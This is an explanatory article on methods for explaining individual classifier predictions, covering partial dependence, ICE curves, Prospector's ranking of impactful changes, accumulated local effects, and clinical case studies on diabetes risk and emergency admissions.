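# Explaining a Classifier's Individual Predictions to Its Users

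## What it means to explain a single prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class. It might label an email as spam or ordinary mail, an X-ray as healthy or diseased, or a patient as at high or low risk of an illness. Most classifiers learn to do this from past cases with a recorded outcome, and many combine their inputs in ways too complex for a person to follow. To explain a single prediction is to say why the classifier gave the answer it did for one particular input.

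Users need a prediction explained because they have to act on it. A doctor who reads that a patient's risk is high must decide whether to believe it and what to do about it. Researchers have proposed many methods to help with this. One is Prospector, a visual tool from 2016 that lets an analyst change a patient's data with sliders and watch how the predicted risk changes. For any such method, we can ask whether its explanations lead people to trust the right predictions, and whether acting on those explanations changes the patient's health or only the score.

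### Scores, thresholds and black boxes

A classifier's inputs are called features. For a patient, they might include age, glucose level and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight in relation to height. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) defines a classifier as a function that takes a set of feature values and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class. In a probabilistic classifier the scores add up to 1, so with two classes, one score determines the other. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.30 for a disease have it.

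To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which to act. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates a woman's risk of ovarian cancer before surgery. The example assumes that 95 in 100 women die or suffer severe illness if their cancer goes undetected, and 15 in 100 if doctors find it, so detection spares 80 in 100. It also assumes that 5 in 100 women who have surgery on a benign tumour suffer serious complications. For a calibrated model, the threshold with the lowest expected harm is the harm of a needless intervention divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a needed one, which here is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 0.06. The threshold that produces the fewest wrong classifications in the same data is 0.31, because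 that criterion counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

A woman with a score of 0.20 is therefore high-risk by one threshold and low-risk by the other, though neither she nor the model has changed. Wynants and colleagues conclude that the threshold is not part of the model. So "why is her score 0.20?" and "why did the clinic call her high-risk?" are separate questions, and the classifier alone can't answer the second.

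A black box is a model that people study only through its inputs and outputs, whether or not they could read its inner workings. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, contrast this with the white-box approach of displaying a model's structure. A readable structure doesn't always make a model easy to understand. Krause and colleagues ask how anyone could interpret a model with hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, even though such rules are known for their clarity.

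### Local and global, model-agnostic and model-specific

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour. The two can differ without either being wrong. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with points on a plane, where the two coordinates are the features and one class fills a right-angled triangle. Both features matter equally over the whole data set, but close to either of the triangle's two shorter sides, a point's class depends almost entirely on one coordinate. A reader who relied on the global ranking would misunderstand why a point there has its class.

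Some explanation methods use the structure of one kind of model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example is naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class. It multiplies together one factor per feature, so taking logarithms turns the prediction into a sum with one term per feature. Trained on the Titanic's passenger list, it gave one passenger a 67% chance of survival, against 32% for passengers in general. The passenger's sex accounted for the whole increase, while travelling third class lowered the chance and being an adult lowered it slightly. Similarly, in a decision tree, the branches that a case follows from root to leaf are the reasons for its class.

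Model-agnostic methods work for any classifier because they need only its inputs and outputs. This is useful in practice because models get replaced. If a hospital switches to a more accurate classifier of another type, it must also replace any model-specific explanations, and the staff must learn to read the new ones. A general method also lets them compare how two models assess the same patient.

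This flexibility has drawbacks. Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his book on interpretable machine learning, that methods which divide a prediction among the features are themselves a kind of model on top of the model, and so may be a poor basis for justifying high-stakes decisions. LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, is one of these methods. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda on keeping AI systems in line with their operators' intentions, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider it unclear whether black-box methods will scale to evaluating highly capable systems.

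### Three uses of an explanation

People want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

One purpose of an explanation is to help a user decide whether to trust a prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes this from trust in a model. A doctor may trust a model to behave reasonably in general and still doubt its prediction for a particular patient. She can compare the reasons for the prediction with what she knows of medicine and of the patient. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The paper mentions earlier evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations, but greater acceptance is an improvement only when the recommendation is good.

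Developers use explanations to find faults in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a data set in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A classifier can exploit this accidental correlation, and a developer who looks only at the raw data and the predictions will have great trouble noticing. The fault becomes obvious once the identification number appears in a list of reasons for a prediction. A developer doing this kind of check has little interest in any single patient and may read dozens of local explanations looking for a pattern.

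The remaining purpose is to decide what to do about the case. Molnar, in *Goals of Interpretability*, describes a telephone company whose model predicts which customers will cancel their contracts. The marketing department can do little with the prediction until it knows why a customer is likely to leave. Similarly, a patient with a high predicted risk and an applicant refused a loan both want recourse, meaning steps they can take to get a better prediction or decision. An explanation has to do more for this purpose than for the others. "She is 80 years old" may be an excellent reason to believe a high risk score, but it gives the doctor nothing to change. Other features can be changed but are only signs of the illness, so changing them lowers the score without making the patient any less ill.

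Molnar lists slightly different goals: improving the model, justifying it and its predictions, and discovering insights. He discusses the refused applicant under justification. Krause and colleagues also name trust, diagnostics and discovery. Action on a single case should be listed separately because mistakes there directly affect the patient.

### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

Developers usually judge a classifier on a test set, a portion of the data that they keep out of training. If the classifier is right about 90% of the test patients, that is good evidence of its accuracy for similar patients as a group, but much weaker evidence that it is right about any one patient. The errors may cluster among people who resemble that patient, and the overall figure would not show this.

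Individual scores are also less certain than they look. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies CRASH, a model for patients with traumatic brain injury, to a hypothetical 54-year-old. The estimated risk of death or severe disability within six months is 0.59, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 0.477 to 0.693. This interval reflects only the chance variation in who was included in the training data, and it tends to be wider for people with unusual combinations of features. Small differences can matter near a threshold. In another of the paper's examples, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation estimates his risk at 0.051, but averaging over the uncertainty in that equation gives 0.047, which changes the recommendation to no biopsy.

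Changing the model can change a patient's predicted risk much more. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, a study of cardiovascular risk in English primary care, looked at women whose ten-year risk was between 9 and 10% under the QRISK2 model. Under one alternative model, the middle 95% of these women had risks from 4.4 to 16.5%. Doctors typically use a threshold of 10% for prescribing statins, according to *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, so the choice of model could decide who gets the drug. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* compared models tuned to different measures of performance. Many differed strongly in their individual predictions, even when they agreed on the class of more than 70% of patients.

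An explanation does not fix this. Baehrens and colleagues state that their notion of explanation is unrelated to the size of the model's error, so one can explain a wrong prediction as readily as a right one. But an explanation does give the doctor something to check against her own knowledge.

Test accuracy is no better a guide to faults, because the test set normally comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same accidental patterns. Molnar notes that relying on such patterns often doesn't reduce measured performance and may even improve it. Ribeiro and colleagues found a text classifier that was right on 94% of held-out documents for reasons unrelated to their subject. Test accuracy also doesn't show how to treat a patient. A test set of ordinary records measures how well the model predicted what happened to people as they were, and nobody in it had their glucose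 lowered to see whether that would prevent the illness.

### Removing features and following gradients

*Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances* (Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, 2008) presented an early general method, which measures how much the prediction changes when the classifier no longer has the value of a feature. One can express the change as a difference in probability, a log odds ratio, or an amount of information. Most classifiers cannot leave a feature blank, and retraining the model without it is slow because each feature or group of features requires another round of training. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko instead kept the trained model and averaged its predictions over the values that the feature might have taken.

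Removing one feature at a time can make important features appear irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the expression "1 OR 1", criticising a method Kononenko had earlier helped develop. The expression is true if at least one of its parts is true, so hiding either 1 alone doesn't change the result. The method therefore finds that neither value contributed anything, although together they are the entire reason for the result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead examined all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features.

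Baehrens and colleagues instead explain a prediction with a gradient. Let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns to the positive class for an input x. The explanation for a particular input x₀ is the gradient ∇p(x₀), which has one entry per feature. Each entry is the rate at which p changes as that feature increases slightly from its value in x₀. A positive entry means that a small increase raises the probability, a negative entry means that it lowers the probability, and the size of the entry measures how strongly. For classifiers that output only a class, they first fit a second classifier that imitates the original and then take the gradient of the imitation.

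They tried the method on 6,512 chemical compounds with known results on the Ames test, a standard laboratory test of whether a substance causes mutations in DNA. They trained the model on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for the other 4,512. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten that chemists already associated with mutations came near the top. The tenth occurred in very few compounds. Five substructures with a known protective effect had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

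A global ranking misses how differently the model treats steroids and the other compounds. An epoxide, a small ring containing an oxygen atom, raised the predicted probability of mutation in almost all the non-steroids that contained one, but the gradient was slightly below zero in almost all the steroids with an epoxide. This difference reflects a real chemical effect, as other researchers had described the immunity of steroids to epoxides in 1983.

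Gradients fail as explanations where the predicted probability, p, does not change. At the centre of a tight cluster of positive cases, p may be at its maximum, so the gradient is zero for every feature, including the one that separates the cluster from its neighbours. Second derivatives can sometimes show which feature matters, but they do not show whether to raise or lower it, and they are also zero where p is flat.

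### The example patient

We can use a small invented model to compare explanation methods on the same case. It predicts the risk of an illness from two yes/no features, high glucose and high BMI, as follows.

| | Normal BMI | High BMI |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal glucose** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **High glucose** | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The example patient has high glucose and high BMI, so the predicted risk is 0.80. This is above the decision threshold of 0.50, which puts the patient in the high-risk class. According to the formula of Wynants and colleagues, a threshold of 0.50 implies that an unnecessary intervention does as much harm as a necessary one does good. Thresholds for serious illness are usually lower, but 0.50 keeps the example simple.

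Anyone can read this model in full, but it is hard to say how much of the 0.80 is due to glucose because the features interact. The effect of each depends on the value of the other. High glucose adds 0.30 to a patient's risk when BMI is normal and 0.60 when BMI is high. High BMI adds 0.10 when glucose is normal and 0.40 when glucose is high.

The example patient's risk is 0.70 higher than that of a patient with neither feature. The smaller effects, 0.30 and 0.10, add up to only 0.40, while the larger ones, 0.60 and 0.40, add up to 1.00. Neither sum equals 0.70 because 0.30 of the risk appears only when both features are present. One could split that 0.30 equally between the features, give it all to glucose as the stronger feature, or leave it undivided, but the table gives no basis for choosing among these options.

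## How Prospector finds changes that lower a patient's predicted risk

*Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) presented Prospector at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. The paper includes a case study of data scientists who were improving models to detect the onset of diabetes.

Reports on predictive models usually list the top features, each with a weight. In *Data-Driven Healthcare*, a set of slides on visual tools for medical records, Perer objects that such a list doesn't show how a feature's values affect the prediction and can't be used to test a hypothesis on the model. For example, a large weight for glucose doesn't show a doctor whether risk climbs steadily with glucose or jumps at a certain level, or whether a level of 140 instead of 160 would change a particular patient's predicted risk.

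### Partial dependence

Prospector builds on partial dependence, a technique that the statistician Jerome Friedman described in 2001. The partial dependence of a model on a feature is the average prediction over a set of cases when that feature has the same chosen value in all of them. Krause and colleagues give the formula as

pdp_f(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ pred(xᵢ), with feature f equal to v in every xᵢ

Here N is the number of patients, xᵢ is the i-th patient's record, pred is the function that turns a record into a score, and v is the value chosen for feature f. The other features keep their original values.

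Molnar observes in his doctoral thesis that most model-agnostic methods follow the same four steps, which he calls sampling, intervention, prediction and aggregation. To compute the partial dependence on BMI, an analyst takes a set of patients (sampling), sets their BMI to 30 (intervention), runs the classifier on the altered records (prediction) and averages the results (aggregation). Repeating this for other BMI values produces a curve.

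Perer illustrates the calculation with eight invented patients. The table leaves out two features from his example, eyebrows and teeth, which have no obvious connection with diabetes.

| Patient | Diabetes diagnoses on record | BMI, changed to | Glucose | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 120 | healthy |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 100 | sick |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 140 | sick |
| 4 | 1 | 30 | 0 | sick |
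| 5 | 87 | 30 | 200 | sick |
| 6 | 1 | 30 | 140 | sick |
| 7 | 7 | 30 | 160 | sick |
| 8 | 0 | 30 | 0 | sick |

The classifier predicts that seven of the eight are sick. If "sick" counts as 1 and "healthy" as 0, the partial dependence at a BMI of 30 is 7/8, or 0.875. This is one point on the curve, whose BMI axis on Perer's next slide runs from 15 to 35. If the classifier returned scores instead, the analyst would average the eight scores.

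Two of these patients have a glucose level of 0, which no living person has, so the zeros presumably stand for missing measurements. Missing values can distort the curve in real data too. Krause and colleagues show a partial dependence curve on which the predicted risk rises with the glucose level but dips at the average. Whoever prepared the data had replaced missing measurements with the average, so most of the patients had that value. An average glucose level in the training data therefore usually meant that the measurement was missing, and was little help in predicting whether the patient would become ill.

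The dip helps a developer find the fault, but it could easily mislead someone looking for ways to help a patient. If a doctor changes the glucose value in a patient's record from high to average, the score drops partly because the record now resembles those of people whose glucose wasn't measured, and that part of the drop is unrelated to the patient's actual glucose level.

### What the average hides

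A partial dependence curve shows an average over patients, and it may not describe any one of them. Suppose that half the patients in the example model from the previous section have high glucose, and half have normal glucose. Changing everyone's BMI from normal to high raises the average risk by 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.50. But the risk rises by only 0.10 for patients with normal glucose, and by 0.40 for those with high glucose. The curve can even be flat for a feature that affects every patient's predicted risk, if the feature raises the risk of half the patients by as much as it lowers the risk of the other half.

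In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, which they named an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves, so drawing them separately leaves out the last step, which Molnar calls aggregation.

Drawing the curves together shows whether the feature interacts with others. In a model that adds up the effects of its features, all the ICE curves for BMI would be parallel, because a given change in BMI would change every patient's score by the same amount. Goldstein and colleagues include a visual test for this additive structure. In the example model, the curve for patients with high glucose is four times as steep as the curve for the rest. Different slopes show that BMI interacts with another feature, but not which one. An analyst might find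 out by colouring the curves by glucose level, then by age, and so on.

Later tools offer both kinds of curve. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a program that draws the curve for the data point the user selects and, as a separate option, the average curve over the whole data set. In its example, a neural network predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. The network associates high capital gains with a high income and small ones with a low income, but doesn't clearly associate zero gains with either, a pattern that a single weight for capital gains couldn't express.

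### The bars for a single patient

If N is 1 in the partial dependence formula, the result is the ICE curve of one patient. Prospector displays this curve for each feature as a coloured bar that covers the feature's possible values. The colour at each point shows the risk the model would predict if the patient had that value and her other features stayed the same. A circular label marks her actual value.

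The user can drag the label along the bar and watch the prediction change. She can also move several labels to create a fictional patient who is in neither the training nor the test data. Krause and colleagues consider such simulated cases a promising way to probe a model, and note that developers use them much less than real ones. If Prospector has information about which values are impossible, it greys them out. If the user drags a label into a grey area, the label snaps back to the last possible value.

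For the example patient, who has high glucose and high BMI, Prospector would show two short bars. The glucose bar would be coloured for a risk of 0.80 at "high", where her label is, and 0.20 at "normal". The BMI bar would be coloured for 0.80 at "high" and 0.40 at "normal". So changing only her glucose to normal lowers her predicted risk by 0.60, and changing only her BMI to normal lowers it by 0.40.

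These bars are faithful to the model because every colour on them is the model's own output for a particular record, not the output of a simpler model fitted in its place. If a doctor sees an implausible bar, such as one on which the risk falls as glucose rises, the model behaves that way for this patient, and the doctor has a reason to distrust the prediction. A plausible bar gives less reason to trust it, because a model can respond sensibly to each feature and still be wrong about the patient.

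### Local importance and impactful changes

Some medical databases have tens of thousands of features, according to Perer, so Prospector lists the bars in a scrollable column and lets the user choose their order. If the model provides its own feature weights, the user can sort by those. She can also sort by local importance, which measures how much a feature matters for this patient, or by "impactful changes". When she sorts by impactful changes, a white circular label on each bar marks a suggested new value for the feature.

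Krause and colleagues say only that local importance is a new model-agnostic measure that depends solely on partial dependence. *Identifying and ranking risk factors using trained predictive models* (Krause, Ng and Perer, 2022), a patent by Prospector's inventors, defines it in more detail. IBM applied for the patent on 3 May 2016, in the same month as the CHI conference. The account below follows the patent, and the formula in Prospector itself may differ in its details.

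In IBM's patent, the program first lists every value of each feature that occurs in the patient database. For a numerical feature, it can instead allow any value between the lowest and highest observed. If the patients' LDL cholesterol runs from 80 to 450 mg/dL, a value of 96.7 is then allowed even if no patient has exactly that level. For each real patient, the program then makes a series of trial patients, each a copy with a single value replaced by another allowed value. It runs every trial patient through the trained model and records the predicted risk.

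It then looks for the change that alters the prediction the most for the least alteration of the patient. These two aims conflict, since the largest change in the prediction may require a very large change in the feature, so the patent combines them in one quantity. Let a be the patient's current value for a feature, x a possible new value, p(a) and p(x) the predicted risks with those values, and σ the standard deviation of the feature in the database, which measures how widely patients' values are spread. The program chooses the x that maximises

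|p(x) − p(a)| · 1/(σ√(2π)) · e^(−(x − a)² / (2σ²))

The first factor is the size of the change in the prediction. The other two form a bell curve centred on the patient's current value, so changes to nearby values get more weight than changes to distant ones. Relative to a tiny change, a change of one standard deviation has a weight of 0.61, a change of two has 0.14, and a change of three has 0.01.

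Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 0.80, and lowering her glucose by one standard deviation would reduce the risk to 0.60, while lowering it by two would reduce the risk to 0.20. Leaving out the factor they share, the smaller change scores 0.20 × 0.61 = 0.12 and the larger one 0.60 × 0.14 = 0.08. The smaller change therefore ranks higher, even though it reduces her risk by only a third as much and leaves it above a decision threshold of 0.50. The patent also mentions a variant that looks for the smallest change that would shift the prediction by a fixed amount. This variant is closer to methods that search for a change large enough to reverse a decision.

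The patent doesn't clearly separate local importance from impactful changes. In one place it bases local importance on the range of predictions that a feature can produce, with more weight on nearby values, but elsewhere it defines it as the smallest change with the largest effect. On the most natural reading, the x that maximises the formula is the suggested new value, and the maximum determines the feature's rank.

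For the example patient, this ranking depends on how common each feature is in the database. If we code "normal" as 0 and "high" as 1, and half the patients have high glucose and half have high BMI, both standard deviations are 0.5. Glucose then scores 0.065 and BMI 0.043, so glucose comes first, as expected from its larger effect. But if only one patient in ten has high glucose, its standard deviation is 0.3, and the step from high to normal is more than three standard deviations long. The score for glucose falls to 0.003, and BMI comes first. The order changes only because the other patients in the database are different. The model and the patient are the same, and changing her glucose would still lower her predicted risk by 0.60.

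A similar problem arises with units. The standard deviation of glucose is about 18 times as large in mg/dL as in mmol/L. Because the formula divides by σ, the score for glucose is about 18 times smaller in mg/dL. Anyone who ranks features by this score should first rescale them to the same standard deviation.

The formula also ignores the direction of the change. For a patient with a risk of 0.95, there is little room for an increase, so the largest changes will be reductions. For a patient with a risk of 0.05, the most "impactful" changes are likely to be those that increase the risk. This helps a developer who wants to know what the model is sensitive to, but not a patient who wants to stay healthy. The patent also describes a signed version that considers only decreases or only increases. A doctor looking for ways to lower a patient's score needs the version for decreases.

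### A patient whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.45

Perer's slides show one invented patient with seven diabetes diagnoses on record, a BMI of 22 and a glucose level of 160. This record differs from that of patient 7 in the table only in BMI. The predicted risk is 0.95. On the next slide, the glucose level is 140, the BMI is 20, and the risk is 0.45.

The normal range of BMI for adults runs from 18.5 to just under 25, so both 22 and 20 are normal. Someone who took the slides as advice would lose weight despite already being at a normal weight, going from about 67 to about 61 kilograms if they were 1.75 metres tall. Nothing in the example suggests that this would make the person healthier. The model gives the second record a lower score than the first, but that doesn't show whether losing the weight would prevent any illness, which is a question about causes.

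The slides don't show how much each of the two changes contributed. Perhaps the lower glucose level accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and losing weight would hardly improve even the score. An analyst with Prospector could check this in a few seconds by dragging the BMI label back to 22. She should do so before anyone discusses the result with a patient, because a combination of changes can easily include some that have no effect on the score.

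No treatment will remove the seven past diagnoses from the patient's record, but Prospector lets the user drag their label as freely as the one for glucose. The patent also lists age and gender as typical features. The ranking formula doesn't account for whether a patient could make a change, so a feature that nobody can alter may well come first. The user has to pick out the changeable features herself.

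### Changes that only work together

Prospector ranks changes to one feature at a time, so it misses effects that depend on a combination of changes. Normalising both glucose and BMI would lower the example patient's predicted risk by 0.70, which is less than the sum of the two separate reductions. Once her glucose is normal, normalising her BMI lowers the risk by only a further 0.10. Someone who adds up the effects shown by the two bars will therefore expect far too much of the second change.

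The opposite error is more serious, because the ranking then misses a change that would work. Suppose a different model predicts a risk of 0.80 for anyone with high glucose, high BMI or both, and 0.10 for everyone else. For a patient with both, changing either feature alone has no effect, so both bars have the same colour from end to end and both features score zero for local importance. Yet changing the two together would reduce the risk by 0.70. This is the "1 OR 1" problem that Štrumbelj and Kononenko found with removing one feature at a time, and replacing a value instead of removing it doesn't solve it.

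The user can still discover the reduction by dragging both labels, as Perer's example shows, but she can't tell from the ranking that this pair is worth trying. For a patient with 100 features of 50 possible values each, trying every change to a single feature takes about 5,000 runs of the model, and trying every combination of values for every pair of features takes more than 12 million. Methods for finding counterfactual explanations use a computer to search much more efficiently than this, which a user dragging labels by hand can't do.

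*FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for visualising interactions among several features in a single prediction. It lists the lack of such a function among Prospector's limitations and describes some alternatives. Britton's tool VINE groups ICE curves of similar shape, so an analyst can see which kinds of patient respond to a feature in the same way. Other methods use a decision tree to divide the cases into subgroups with little interaction and draw a partial dependence curve for each. Herbinger takes this approach in her thesis to find regions of the data where an average represents the individual cases. In the example model, such a method would separate the patients with high glucose from the rest, and each group's curve would be correct for everyone in it.

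These methods show someone who wants to change a prediction that the effect of BMI depends on glucose, so she can't simply add up their separate effects. But she still has to work out which set of changes would lower this patient's score.

### Patients who could not exist

Every trial patient differs from a real patient in exactly one value. The method in IBM's patent takes the new values from the patient database to make the inputs realistic, but this guarantees only that each value is realistic by itself. The patent's example patient record includes height, weight and BMI. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so if the program changes a patient's BMI from 30 to 20 and leaves the height and weight alone, no such person could exist.

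Most features depend on each other less rigidly, but the same problem occurs in milder forms. People with a high BMI tend to have higher blood pressure, and people with seven diabetes diagnoses tend to take diabetes medication. Molnar identifies dependent features as a common pitfall of interpretation methods. The greyed-out values offer limited protection, because someone has to know in advance which values are impossible, and a BMI of 20 is impossible only for certain combinations of height and weight.

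Such records are a problem because the training data determine the model's scores only near real patients. Elsewhere, the scores depend on how that type of model extrapolates. Suppose that nobody with a normal BMI has high glucose, and that half the patients have a normal BMI. The example model's score of 0.40 for normal BMI and high glucose then applies to no real patient, but it still enters the partial dependence at high glucose, which is the average of 0.40 and 0.80, or 0.60. Another model might predict 0.90 for that empty group and agree with the first model on every real patient, so no test set of real patients could distinguish the two. Its partial dependence at high glucose would nevertheless be 0.85 instead of 0.60.

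The bars for a single patient have the same weakness, and drawing ICE curves instead of an average doesn't help, since both use the same trial records. The weakness also affects the suggestion for the example patient. If nobody in the training data has high glucose with a normal BMI, then the score of 0.40 that she would get by normalising her BMI alone is an extrapolation. The score of 0.20 for lowering her glucose alone is better supported, because that combination does occur in the data, but Prospector shows both scores in the same way.

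Accumulated local effects (ALE) are an alternative to partial dependence that largely avoids these impossible records. The method divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each interval, it takes only the patients whose actual value lies inside it and calculates how much their predictions change, on average, when the feature moves from the lower end of the interval to the upper end. It then adds up these averages from one interval to the next. Suppose the average change is 0.02 for glucose between 100 and 120, 0.10 between 120 and 140, and 0.25 between 140 and 160. The accumulated effect is then 0.02 at 120, 0.12 at 140 and 0.37 at 160. The last step uses only patients whose actual glucose is between 140 and 160, with the BMI and medication that usually accompany that level, and moves their glucose by no more than the width of the interval.

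*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses the same idea to measure how important each feature is to a model, and describes a dilemma that also applies to Prospector. A common measure of importance shuffles one feature's values among all the cases, which creates unrealistic combinations. Shuffling only among otherwise similar cases can avoid these, but a feature closely related to others then has little room to vary and appears less important than it is. The paper regards this underestimation as just as serious as extrapolating to unrealistic combinations, and proposes measures based on ALE to avoid both.

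For a slider, the equivalent remedy would be to allow only values that fit the rest of the patient's record. With height and weight in the record, the BMI label couldn't move, and BMI would appear to have no effect on the prediction. But if the model uses both weight and BMI, an unrestricted slider that changes only one of them shows only part of the reduction in predicted risk that losing weight would produce. A better slider would change the weight and recalculate BMI to match. That is simple for BMI, which has a formula, but for blood pressure or glucose someone would first have to establish how much they change when a person loses weight.

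ALE doesn't remove this difficulty, because its curve is an average over many patients. In the last step of the example above, going from a glucose level of 160 to 140 lowers the prediction by 0.25 on average for patients in that range. Perer's patient, with seven diagnoses and a risk of 0.95, may differ greatly from them. The analyst can still check that patient's bar against the ALE curve. If the bar shows a much larger reduction than the curve does, the patient may be unusual or the model may be extrapolating, and she should look for similar patients in the database before relying on the suggestion.

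## Who used such tools and what they did with them

Checking a suggested change against similar patients requires time, access to the database and some idea of how models go wrong. A data scientist usually has all three, but a busy doctor may have none. Krause and colleagues evaluated Prospector with data scientists, and researchers later tried related tools with doctors, nurses and patients.

### Data scientists and their diabetes models

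Five data scientists working from electronic medical records took part in a four-month case study evaluating Prospector. According to Perer, they were predicting the onset of diabetes for 4,000 patients.

The dip in predicted risk at the average glucose level came from filled-in measurements. An analyst can tell this from the histogram of glucose values that Krause and colleagues show below the curve, because real measurements wouldn't be so concentrated at a single value.

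Filling in missing values can produce a dip in predicted risk, as in this invented example. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients never had their glucose measured, so their records contain the average, 110, and 56 of them (8%) later develop diabetes. Another 20 patients have a measured level of 110, and 4 of them (20%) develop diabetes. The model can't distinguish the two groups, so it learns from 720 patients with a level of 110, of whom 60 became ill, and predicts a risk of about 8%. At 105 and 115, where nearly all the values are real, it predicts about 20%. A test set with the same filled-in values wouldn't reveal the problem. A common fix is to add a yes/no feature that records whether the patient's glucose was measured.

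The users in this case study were data scientists. Krause and colleagues did not test whether clinicians could use Prospector to treat patients or measure any patient's health. The case study therefore provides no evidence that the tool enabled medical professionals to act on predictions, although people sometimes describe the work that way. They may be misreading the phrase "actionable insights", which Krause and colleagues use for one of the tool's aims, since a data scientist usually acts on an insight by repairing the data or the model.

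The case study also had no comparison group working on the same records with ordinary plots, so we can't tell how many faults the five data scientists would have found anyway. Krause and colleagues describe their examples as "initial anecdotal evidence" that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy, and they list user studies among the next steps.

### An emergency department in New York

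The users of a later tool included a doctor. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a year of work with this doctor and a machine-learning expert, both from NYU Langone Medical Center. The hospital wanted to shorten waiting times in its emergency department. Preparing a bed for an admitted patient takes about two hours, during which the patient occupies an emergency bed that someone else needs. Staff could start preparing the bed earlier if a model predicted the admission. The earliest useful information on record is the medication the emergency doctor orders, so the team tried to predict admissions from medication alone.

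Their first data set covered 5,980 patients, with a yes/no feature for each of 398 medications. The hospital admitted 28% of these patients. A neural network reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.80 on the test patients. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

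To explain a prediction, the program starts with all of the patient's medications and removes the one whose removal changes the score the most. It repeats this until the predicted outcome switches from admission to discharge or the reverse. If no single removal changes the score, it removes a medication at random. The explanation is the set of removed medications, minus any that made no difference. This method can find combinations that Prospector's ranking misses. The program also groups patients who have the same explanation and shows how often the model was right about each group.

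The most common explanation was sodium chloride, the salt solution in an intravenous drip, and many of the predictions it explained were wrong. The network predicted admission if the patient also received other drugs, and discharge if the drip was the only treatment. Doctors use a drip to hydrate patients or to deliver other drugs, so it is a weak sign of how ill someone is. The network did badly for similar reasons on patients who received diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast agent for scans. An order for the agent shows that the doctor suspected something, but not what the scan found.

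For some patients, no model could have done better with the same data. Patients whose only drugs were ipratropium bromide and albuterol sulfate, two treatments for lung disease, had identical records, so any classifier had to give them all the same score. The hospital admitted these patients at the same rate as patients in general. Other explanations agreed with medical knowledge. The antibiotic vancomycin and the heart failure drug furosemide were strong signs of admission, while ibuprofen was a sign that the patient would go home.

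The team then collected a larger data set, which covered 154,580 patients and included diagnoses. The explanations revealed further problems. The most common explanation was that the patient had no medication at all. It applied to 62,776 patients, about half the test set, and the hospital had admitted 11,394 of them. The team suspected an error in how the hospital's system captured the data. Without the diagnoses, the best model's AUC was only 0.68, but it rose to 0.80 when the team left out the patients with no medication.

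When the team added the diagnoses and kept those patients, the AUC rose to 0.88. But the explanations consisted almost entirely of diagnoses, which made the team suspicious. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so the model was roughly a table of admission rates by diagnosis. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, because the features contain information about the answer. The largest group was the 2,619 patients with the diagnosis "Unspecified", about 80% of whom the hospital had admitted. An earlier policy had allowed doctors to omit the diagnosis for patients they admitted, so a missing diagnosis was a sign of admission.

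A prediction that needs the final diagnosis comes too late to save much time. Krause and colleagues therefore concluded that the model based on medication alone was more useful, even though it was less accurate. They argue that staff who know its weaknesses can accept its confident predictions early and wait for the doctor's decision in ambiguous cases. This seems reasonable, but they didn't test it. They don't report any change in waiting times or compare the staff with a team that had only the usual accuracy figures, and both of the hospital's experts co-wrote the paper. The faults in the data are stronger evidence, since anyone with the same records could confirm them.

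Most of these discoveries required the doctor's knowledge. A data scientist could see that predictions for patients with the contrast agent were often wrong, but might not know why. The hospital's experts also noticed possible problems with care, such as patients who had gone home after receiving drugs that usually indicate a serious condition. Krause and colleagues suggest that such cases could help the hospital improve its procedures, but don't report that it changed any.

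### A diabetes dashboard for health workers and patients

Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, designed a tool for nurses and doctors to use in consultations. They first asked four Slovenian health workers about an existing dashboard that displayed feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The health workers found it too complex. They wanted to see only the most important factors, in simple charts that they could also show to patients.

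The resulting dashboard has five panels. One shows the patient's details and predicted risk. Another, the patient summary, compares the patient's measurements with the recommended ranges and with other patients' values. The other three show the most important risk factors according to the model, recommendations for reducing the risk, and how the risk has changed over time. The underlying model's predictions were correct for 91% of the test patients.

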